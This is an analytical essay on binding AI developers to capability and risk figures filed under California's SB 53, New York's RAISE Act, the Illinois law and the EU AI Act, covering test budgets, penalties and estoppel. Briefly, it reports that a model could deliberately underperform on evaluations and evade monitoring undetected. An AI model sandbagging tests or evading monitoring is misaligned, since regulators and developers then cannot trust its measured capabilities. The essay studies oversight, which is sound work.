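# Binding AI developers to capability or risk claims made in regulatory filings

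## What developers file and what it means to hold them to it

California and the European Union require companies that train the most capable AI models to file statements about those models with the government, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The statements describe what a model can do, what serious harm it might cause and what precautions the company takes, and they rest largely on the company's own tests. Few agencies have the staff, legal access or computing power to repeat those tests. When a developer tells an agency that its model is poor at hacking, the agency mostly has to take the developer's word, so the law has to settle what follows if the claim turns out to be wrong.

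California and New York laws target frontier developers, companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The most important part of these developers' statements is the filed figure, a number or rating of a model's capability or risk that a developer submits to an agency or publishes because a law requires it.

### The documents

The broadest document is the safety framework, a developer's own published rules for testing its models and deciding what safeguards each level of risk requires. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reports that under SB 53, a framework must set out the developer's capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, its mitigations and its internal governance. The developer must review the framework every year and publish changes within 30 days. A system card is narrower and reports test results and safeguards for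 the particular model it is published with. Developers issued system cards for years without any legal duty. But SB 53 also requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, and a system card can contain that report (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), so a test score in a system card may now be a legally required statement.

Other filings go only to officials. Large frontier developers send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, often before release. They do this every three months or, under the provision quoted in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. New York will require confidential summaries on similar terms, according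 to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Cooley.

Both states also require developers to report incidents, such as losing control of a model. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's short form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether the model was being used internally, according to the section of the state code on Counsel Stack.

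The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the threshold for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The company may include arguments that its model poses no such risk despite its size, so the notification can contain a substantive claim about danger. Developers may also have to disclose risks under securities law, which is separate from AI law. A company that sells shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission describing the risks that could hurt investors, which for an AI developer include risks from its own models.

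### Scores, ratings, forecasts and promises

These documents contain quite different kinds of claims. OpenAI's publications on GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, include good examples of most of these kinds.

A measured figure is a test score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A score can be wrong because the test was run badly. Nineteen days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the original runs. A score can also be calculated correctly and still mislead. OpenAI worried that the ExploitBench material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

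A rating places the model in a risk tier. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that label. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. "Many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation, so two assessors could agree on every score and still choose different tiers. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met it.

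OpenAI also said it believed that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. This is a forecast, because it concerns harm that has not happened. A forecast can turn out wrong even if the person who made it was honest and careful, and a court will usually ask whether the speaker believed it and had some basis for it.

Promises are different again, because it is the developer's later conduct that makes them false. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' frameworks, quotes one developer's promise to test its models with resources matched to those of likely attackers. It gives the passage 75% and calls for more detail on what resources the developer assumes attackers have and how much computing power the developer will use. Without that detail, a regulator could hardly show that the developer had broken its promise.

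### Eight tasks or thirty

Suppose a developer files a system card stating that its model completes 8 of 100 hacking tasks. The stated conditions are one attempt per task, a command line, no hint about whether an answer is correct, and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and testers count them to measure computing effort.) Six months later, an outside tester gives the same model the same 100 tasks, and it completes 30.

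The gap alone does not prove that anyone lied, because test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers write prompts that break a task into steps, connect the model to outside tools, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by about as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

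A larger budget can change the result even without clever techniques. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, succeeded 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a skilled human about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens per task, it succeeded at the same rate on tasks that take a skilled human about 4 hours.

AISI researchers give the effect a simple mathematical form. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let $s_i$ equal 1 if run $i$ ever produces a correct answer and 0 if it never does, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the model has used when the correct answer first appears. Over $N$ runs, the score at budget $t$ is

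$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ is 1 if the answer came within the budget and 0 otherwise. $S(t)$ can only rise or stay flat as $t$ grows. A filed figure is one point on this curve, so $S(2.5\text{ million}) = 0.08$ and $S(50\text{ million}) = 0.30$ can both be true of one model on one day.

Scores also depend on how the tester divides the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that models averaged 42% when each spent its whole budget on one long attempt, and 61% when each split the same budget into ten short attempts and a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. A larger budget doesn't always help much. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 percentage points. Hacking is one of the areas where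 the budget matters most, and all ten models on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

A score filed without its test conditions therefore does not bind the developer. If the developer had filed only "8 of 100", it could explain away any conflicting result by saying that it had meant a smaller budget or a different set of tools. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim without these details is really a claim about a testing configuration. Its audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models found that 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Of the papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. The audit covered journal articles and preprints, and developers may document their own tests better, but the results suggest that evaluators tend to omit test conditions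 unless required to report them.

Courts similarly tend to hold firms to precise words and forgive vague ones. Pao and colleagues describe a 2025 ruling in a suit by General Motors investors over the company's driverless-car unit, Cruise. The judge let claims over "Level 4 autonomy" go forward because an engineering standard defines that term, but found that the investors had no case over "fully driverless." A claim such as "8 of 100 at 2.5 million tokens, one attempt" resembles "Level 4 autonomy," while "limited cyber capability" resembles "fully driverless."

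### Three explanations and three legal tools

With the conditions on record, the dispute over 8 and 30 becomes one about what happened inside the company and afterwards.

The developer may have filed the figure of 8 tasks knowing that the model had completed 30 when its engineers ran the tests with a larger budget. The natural tool in that case is a rule that punishes false statements. Such rules usually require the agency to prove that the falsehood was material, meaning capable of influencing the agency's decision, and many also require proof of scienter, a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or recklessness. The proof is in the developer's test logs and internal messages. The filed sentence may also be literally true, since the model did complete 8 tasks under the conditions given, and the agency would then have to argue that leaving out the 30 made the sentence misleading.

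Or, in the month it filed the 8, the developer's executives told investors in a presentation that the model handles about a third of professional hacking tasks. Here the agency can use a rule against inconsistency. The best-known are the estoppel rules, which stop a party from denying or contradicting an earlier position. Such a rule suits an agency with few engineers, because the agency can compare two documents without testing the model or finding out which number is right. But it must show that the two statements are about the same thing, and the developer will reply that its executives were describing a larger budget or a later version. The rule also doesn't catch a developer that understates the danger to every audience, because its statements are consistent.

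In the remaining case, the figure was true when filed but went out of date. Nobody inside the company had seen a 30. Then tokens became cheaper, outsiders wrote better software for steering the model through long tasks, and the same model could do more. The developer has neither lied nor contradicted itself, so the first two tools don't apply unless another rule required it to update the filing. Making the figure a limit does work, whatever the developer believed. The 8 becomes a declared value, a number the firm chooses and its product must stay within. If a later test finds more, the developer must refile, add safeguards or restrict access, and no one needs to investigate whether it was honest.

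A limit of this kind also catches honest mistakes, such as a low score caused by a misconfigured test or by a model underperforming on purpose. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A developer might file such a score in good faith.

The conditions of the limit are hard to choose. If the limit is 8 tasks at 2.5 million tokens, an outsider who gets the model to complete 30 tasks at 50 million tokens has not shown a breach, and the rule does not cover the change that made the model more dangerous. If the limit is 8 tasks by any method, the developer is responsible for every advance in elicitation that anyone makes after the filing date. It would probably protect itself by declaring a much higher number and accepting the safeguards that go with it, which a safety agency might welcome.

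### What developers gain from each audience

A developer has reasons to tell a safety agency that its model is weak. Under OpenAI's framework, the Critical rating required stronger safeguards during development and before release. The company delayed parts of development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections, and it limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. A lower rating would have let it avoid some of these measures. OpenAI published the higher rating anyway, so the incentive does not always lead a developer to understate its model's abilities, but developers face it each time they choose a tier.

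*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which researchers at Google DeepMind helped write, adds damage to reputation and exposure to lawsuits as reasons to hold back. It also warns that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A rule that punishes only known falsehoods would not solve this problem, because a developer that never runs the 50-million-token test cannot know that it would yield the 30, and so commits no fraud by filing the 8.

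Customers and investors, by contrast, reward claims of high capability. A perfect score on ExploitBench helps sell a model to a security firm, and a company raising money wants its technology to look powerful. In their legal advice to companies, Pao and colleagues recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements, because a court is less likely to measure it against a legal or industry definition. That is sensible advice for a client, but it makes public claims harder to compare with a filed figure.

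Companies have an incentive to list every risk in a prospectus, because shareholders who lose money can sue over one that was left out. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thinks the company played down the danger to sound like a normal business.

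A rule against inconsistency depends on these opposing pressures, because they lead a developer to describe one model in two ways. It also depends on somebody seeing both descriptions. The prospectus and sales material are public, but the quarterly risk summaries go to Cal OES in confidence, so investors and rival companies ordinarily cannot compare the two. That leaves the comparison to the agency's staff.

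## What AI laws say about a false or broken claim

Three American states have passed laws that ban false statements about catastrophic AI risk and also require the largest developers to keep the promises in their own safety frameworks. Because of the second requirement, a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. The European Union relies less on developers' promises. It requires developers to answer the regulator's questions correctly and can fine them heavily when they don't.

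### California

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The words "comply with" allow the state to enforce what used to be a voluntary company policy. But the company decides what the framework says, and only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. A staff analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), confirms that the bill sets no particular standards for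 the disclosures.

A developer can also make material changes to its promises without anyone's approval, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. An attorney general who suspects a breach therefore has to establish which version applied at the time, and the public may not have seen that version for up to a month after the change.

Under the ban on false statements, no frontier developer, large or small, may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The ban covers statements in blog posts, interviews with the chief executive and sales presentations, as well as in system cards and filed documents.

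SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

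The score of 8 hacking tasks out of 100, filed by the developer whose model could complete 30, is part of a statement about catastrophic risk if the system card presents it as evidence that the model could not mount a large attack by itself. If the card instead uses the score to show that the model gives little help to human hackers who supervise it closely, the developer can argue that the ban doesn't cover the claim, because SB 53 counts help to humans only for the listed weapons.

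SB 53 exempts a developer's statement if it was both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances." Good faith concerns what the developer believed, so a developer that knew about the 30 and hid it would lose the exemption. Reasonableness concerns whether a careful company would have made the same statement. A sincere but careless claim can therefore break the law, and the state doesn't have to prove scienter.

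The Act does not define reasonable testing, so it is much less clear how careless a developer has to be. A developer that tested only with the budget of 2.5 million tokens would probably point to what its competitors do. The attorney general could point to AISI's published finding that hacking scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. The Act also does not specify which side has to prove good faith or its absence, which could decide a case where the internal records are sparse.

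SB 53 mostly does not cover a figure that was accurate when published but later became outdated. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, but an outsider's better software for steering the model does not modify the model itself. The developer would face legal risk if it repeated the old figure after learning of a higher one, since that would be hard to call reasonable, or if its framework promised regular retesting and it had done none.

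The same ban covers the quarterly summaries that large developers send to Cal OES, but few people would be able to spot a false one. SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests and requires Cal OES to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. It expressly allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list the summaries among the documents they can share. This could matter because only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and developers send the summaries to Cal OES instead.

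The summary duty covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that rarely assesses this risk has little to send, unless its framework commits it to assessing more often.

Evidence of a false statement may be more likely to come from inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation to the attorney general, if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer that redacts a published document must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators can compare it with the published version.

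The civil penalty under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to false statements, missing or noncompliant documents, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework, but only large frontier developers can incur it. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates the ban but faces no civil penalty under the Act, though its duties under other laws still apply.

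Earlier drafts were stricter. According to the committee's analysis, amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and added the good-faith exception. They also replaced public disclosure of developers' risk assessments for internal use with the confidential summaries.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's ban on false statements and its good-faith exception almost word for word.

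The amendment weakened the Act in most respects, but it made false statements easier to prove. The National Law Review reports that the earlier version forbade developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act. The state would have had to prove what the company knew. The amended version drops "knowingly", so a careless statement can count, and it covers statements made anywhere. But it also drops the reference to omissions. If a developer reports the 8 and leaves out the 30, the state has to show that the omission made the report misleading.

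New York's amendments to the RAISE Act also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

New York's amended Act also drops a rule on test records that would have helped with disputes over elicitation. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original Act required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. With such records, an investigator could quickly find out whether the 8 and the 30 came from different token budgets.

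In other ways, New York gives its regulator more information and authority than California does. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could probably make developers state their token budgets and number of attempts without new legislation. The office may share the confidential risk summaries with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. A developer needs the office's agreement to file these summaries on a schedule other than quarterly, whereas in California it only has to notify Cal OES.

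New York's simplest penalty applies to the disclosure statement that every large frontier developer must file to identify its owners and contacts. If the statement contains false information, the office can, after a hearing, charge the developer $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it. The office does not have to go to court or prove that anyone was careless. A rule like this would suit an agency with few engineers, but this one covers corporate details, not model capabilities.

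Illinois's governor signed the third state law on 6 July 2026. Its ban on false statements starts on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, and its framework duty starts a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's wording for the ban and the good-faith exception, and adopts California's looser requirement to describe how a developer "approaches" each topic. It sets the same penalties as New York's law, lets only the attorney general sue for them and, like New York's law, rules out private lawsuits.

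The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of the published documents and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describing any material deviations. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report and sends one to the state.

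The scope of these audits is debatable. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes them as checks on whether companies comply with their own standards. But the section of the Act that auditors must check also bans false statements, so an auditor arguably has to consider whether the developer's public claims were true. The Act does not require the auditor to test the model. Large developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but a machine-readable score is no more informative than a printed one if the developer leaves out the test conditions.

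Developers may well write one framework for California, Illinois and New York. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI has published a governance framework designed to align with all three laws. If other companies do the same, New York's requirement for detail could improve the documents that California and Illinois enforce. This approach may spread, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

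### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts much of the burden of proof on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. A provider can submit arguments against the systemic-risk label with its notification, but Article 52 requires them to be "sufficiently substantiated." If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps the label. A low test score therefore helps the provider only if it can back the score up, and the Commission can reject the arguments without running its own test.

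The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A provider that objects can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision, but it must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since then.

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the technical documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible if the reply is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

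If those answers aren't enough, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. None of the three state laws gives an agency a comparable power to test a model.

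Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include breaching the Act's rules for general-purpose models, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and refusing access to a model for an evaluation.

The word "incomplete" lets a regulator fine a provider for leaving out information without having to show that the rest was misleading. Suppose the Commission asks for all of a model's hacking results and the provider sends the 8 without the 30. That answer is incomplete, whether or not the 8 was misleading. It is less clear whether this ground for a fine also covers information that a provider volunteers in its Article 52 notification, but the Commission can avoid the problem by formally requesting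 the same information under Article 91.

These fines became available on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, so the duties are not yet fully in force for some older models.

### Proposals in Congress and California

No federal law yet covers the same ground. Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require independent audits, evaluations before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems, according to a summary of Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

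These proposals differ in how much the regulator could do with a doubtful figure. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A regulator that doubted the 8 could withhold approval until it saw better evidence, so the effect would probably be like that of Article 52. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators with access to the test logs could see that engineers had run the model with a larger budget and got 30. The draft would also make developers liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, which would give a developer a reason to find out about the 30 before release.

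All three proposals would bring capability claims before a federal department, and a developer that knowingly lied to it could be prosecuted under the general federal false-statements law. None of the three would override stronger state rules, so state law would still matter. An earlier draft, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, would have overridden certain state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026).

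Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a developer can already meet certain state obligations by complying with a qualifying federal standard. In California and New York, this applies to incident reporting but not to the ban on false statements. The Illinois wording covers the whole Act, but the federal standard would have to require independent audits.

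California may act before Congress does. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory third-party oversight and emergency shutdown powers.

### False statements and broken promises

Suppose two developers each release a new model after testing its hacking ability with 2.5 million tokens per task. Developer A had promised in its framework to run hacking tests with at least 50 million tokens per task before every release, while Developer B had promised only "appropriate" testing. In California, A has broken the law, and its own logs are proof. B has probably done nothing illegal, even though it tested its model just as poorly and the model may be just as dangerous.

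The good-faith exception doesn't protect A, because it applies only to the ban on false statements. If an engineer at A set the budget wrong by accident, and A then sincerely announced after a reasonable check that it had followed its framework, the exception would cover the announcement, but A would still be liable for the breach. New York's and Illinois's laws work the same way.

The two rules therefore affect careful companies differently. A developer can check a precise statement about a past test before publishing it, so the statement is fairly safe if it is true. The developer can't check a promise about next year's tests this way, and each precise promise adds a risk of breaking the law because staff may make mistakes, deadlines may move, or a new model may not suit the promised test.

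If a hypothetical framework contained 40 promises that an outsider could check, and each had a 5% chance of being broken in a given year, the developer should expect $40 \times 0.05 = 2$ breaches a year and up to $2 million in California penalties. With four such promises, it should expect 0.2 breaches and up to $200,000. Neither sum is large for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but a lawsuit from the attorney general would also bring bad publicity. Critics have already alleged breaches of SB 53, so lawyers reviewing a draft framework have good reason to look for promises they can soften.

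The ban on false statements also encourages vagueness, since a phrase like "limited cyber capability" is hard to prove false. But SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the results of their risk assessments, so they have to make some statements. They have much more freedom over how specific their promises are.

Several features of the laws, however, encourage developers to be specific. Publishing a framework with almost no detail about thresholds might itself be a violation, and New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" strengthens that argument. Developers can also amend their frameworks to withdraw promises they no longer want to keep, which makes specific promises less risky for them but also less valuable to everyone else.

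Illinois's audits may help less than hoped, because an auditor can easily confirm that a company did "appropriate" testing. A company with a vague framework will therefore tend to get a clean report. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which companies disclose information and the public judges it, but the public can do so only if the disclosures are specific enough.

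There is a reasonable case for leaving developers this freedom. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A rule that fixed a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task could go out of date within months. But a state could require developers to disclose their test budgets without prescribing them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53, so the state may still have room to ask for more detail.

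Minimum standards would reduce the incentive more directly. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. A provider that promises only "appropriate" testing must still meet that duty. Newsom's baseline standards could do something similar in California, depending on how precisely the state writes them. Until then, the state laws hold developers most firmly to the promises they choose to make precise.

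The table compares the main duties. The New York rules and the Illinois ban on false statements start on 1 January 2027. The Illinois framework and audit duties start in 2028.

| Law | Duty | Standard of fault | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or framework compliance | No violation if the statement was both in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation; large developers only | Attorney general |
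| California SB 53 | Follow the published framework | None stated | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Make no materially false or misleading statement | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million; large developers only | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Follow a framework that describes practices "in detail" | None stated | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
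| New York RAISE Act | File a correct statement of owners and contacts | None stated | $1,000 per day | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois Act | Make no materially false or misleading statement | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million; large developers only | Attorney general |
| Illinois Act | Follow the published framework and obtain a yearly audit | None stated | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
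| EU AI Act | Answer information requests correctly and completely; give access for evaluations | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate systemic-risk models and reduce their risks | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

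## Estoppel and other rules against changing position

Long before there were any AI laws, courts had rules to stop people from gaining by saying one thing and then gaining again by saying the opposite. These rules could apply when a developer states in a regulatory filing that its model completed 8 of 100 hacking tasks, but tells investors in a presentation that the model can complete about a third of them.

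No court appears to have applied any of these rules to an AI safety filing. California's filing duties only began in January 2026, and the rules grew out of lawsuits, tax returns and patents. How they would apply to an AI developer therefore has to be inferred, and in most cases the developer would have the better argument. A tax rule fits best, because courts developed it for an authority that has to rely on what people file.

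### Judicial estoppel

Judicial estoppel stops a party that has won something in one legal proceeding from taking the opposite position in another. The leading federal case is *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), which concerned a river boundary. In 1977 the two states ended a dispute over lobster fishing with a consent judgment, a settlement that a court adopts as its own order. They agreed that "Middle of the River" in a royal decree of 1740 meant the middle of the main navigation channel. In 2000 New Hampshire sued again, claiming that the boundary ran along the Maine shore, which would have given it the whole river and a naval shipyard. The US Supreme Court dismissed the claim because it contradicted New Hampshire's earlier position, without deciding who was right about the history.

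The Court weighed three factors. The later position must clearly conflict with the earlier one. Courts usually ask whether the party persuaded a court to accept its earlier position, because otherwise there is little risk of conflicting rulings. They also ask whether switching would give the party an unfair advantage or unfairly harm its opponent. The Court said these factors were not rigid, and accepted that a party might escape estoppel if its first position was an honest mistake. New Hampshire could not use that excuse because it had researched the decree in the 1970s, when the documents it now relied on were already available.

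The California Court of Appeal set out a stricter list in *Jackson v. Cnty. of Los Angeles* (1997). Eddie Jackson, a safety police officer, hurt his back while restraining a patient. To settle his workers' compensation claim, he and the county agreed that he could work only in a place free from emotional stress, and a workers' compensation judge wrote that restriction into an award of $48,359. The county then took him off the job because police work is stressful. He sued for disability discrimination, which required him to show that he could do the job, but the court did not let him argue that he could.

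The court held that judicial estoppel should apply when:

- the same party has taken two positions
- it took them in judicial or "quasi-judicial" agency proceedings
- the first tribunal adopted the first position or accepted it as true
- the two positions are totally inconsistent
- the first position did not result from ignorance, fraud or mistake.

Jackson's case failed because of the specific restriction on stress. The word "disabled" alone would probably not have defeated it, because workers' compensation law and discrimination law define the word differently. Similarly, a developer that has filed "limited cyber capability" would have more room to change its position than one that has filed a score with its test conditions.

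In *DotConnectAfrica Trust v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2021), the same court considered what makes a proceeding quasi-judicial. DotConnect wanted the right to sell internet addresses ending in .africa. It told a panel of arbitrators that it deserved fuller procedures because it had signed away its right to sue. The panel granted seven requests on that basis, and DotConnect then sued. The court counted the arbitration as quasi-judicial because lawyers had exchanged evidence, filed briefs and presented testimony, and the panel had written a long, reasoned decision. It also held that judicial estoppel covers legal as well as factual positions and does not require bad faith.

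A filing with Cal OES has almost none of these features. The developer sends a summary and officials read it, but they hold no hearing and don't rule on whether the 8 is right. The presentation to investors wasn't a legal proceeding either. The court in *Jackson* noted that estoppel may sometimes be justified even if the tribunal never adopted the earlier position, but that wouldn't help the agency, because neither statement was made to a tribunal.

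The rule would work better if the developer had made its higher claim in court. Suppose it sues a former employee for stealing the model. To show what the theft was worth, it proves that the model completes 30 of the 100 tasks, and it wins damages on that basis. If the attorney general later sues over the 8, a court could stop the developer from arguing that the same model, tested in the same way, never completed more than 8.

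An attorney general could also deliberately create the conditions for estoppel. New Hampshire and Jackson had both settled, and estoppel applied because a tribunal had adopted the settlement terms. A state settling an SB 53 case with a developer could therefore write the model version, the score and the test conditions into a consent judgment. Under a licensing law such as the proposed MONITOR Act, a regulator that held hearings before approving a model would produce similar rulings without waiting for a dispute.

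### Scores that really conflict

Even if there were two formal proceedings, the agency would have to show that the developer's two scores cannot both be true. California courts require that one position "necessarily excludes the other," and a score of 8 with 2.5 million tokens per task doesn't exclude a score of 30 with 50 million. Stating the test conditions makes a filed figure precise, but it also lets the developer reconcile that figure with a higher one.

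The agency can still find some contradictions between tests with different budgets. Because the score $S(t)$ never falls as the budget $t$ grows, a developer contradicts itself if it reports the higher score for the smaller budget. Suppose it told the agency that its model completed 8 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and told investors that the same model completed 30 with 2.5 million. That would require

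$$S(50\text{ million}) = 0.08 < 0.30 = S(2.5\text{ million}),$$

which is impossible if the model, the tools, the tasks and the number of attempts were the same. Luck is an unlikely explanation. If each score came from 100 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{100} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{100}} \approx 0.053,$$

so the gap of 0.22 is about four standard errors. An official could do this check in a few minutes, but only if the developer had stated its test conditions to investors as well as to the agency.

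The developer may also reply that the model has changed. In *New Hampshire v. Maine*, the US Supreme Court pointed out that the facts behind the earlier judgment had not changed, which suggests that it might have let New Hampshire change its position if they had. Developers update their models often, so if a filing names a product but not a version, the developer could argue that the 30 belongs to a later release. The mistake exception could also help if the 8 came from a misconfigured test, or from a model that underperformed on purpose without anyone noticing, because the developer could say that it didn't know the figure was wrong when it filed.

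### Equitable estoppel

Equitable estoppel protects someone who relied on a statement, whereas judicial estoppel protects the courts. The California Supreme Court traces equitable estoppel to an old principle about a person who makes a representation to someone who "deals upon the faith of it." When the first statement was made in an earlier proceeding, the version quoted in *Jackson* requires that the objecting party was an opponent in that proceeding, relied on the statement to its detriment, and would be harmed if the court allowed the change of position.

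An agency would therefore have to show what it did, or chose not to do, because of the 8. If officials only filed the summary away, they did not rely on it in any way a court could see. They might say they would have warned hospitals and power companies if they had known about the 30, but the developer would call that hindsight.

The agency could fix part of this problem by writing to the developer when it receives the summary, saying that it is taking no further steps because the developer reported 8 tasks at 2.5 million tokens. The letter would take almost no effort and would record the agency's reliance. The agency would still need to show harm, such as a lost chance to act before an attack.

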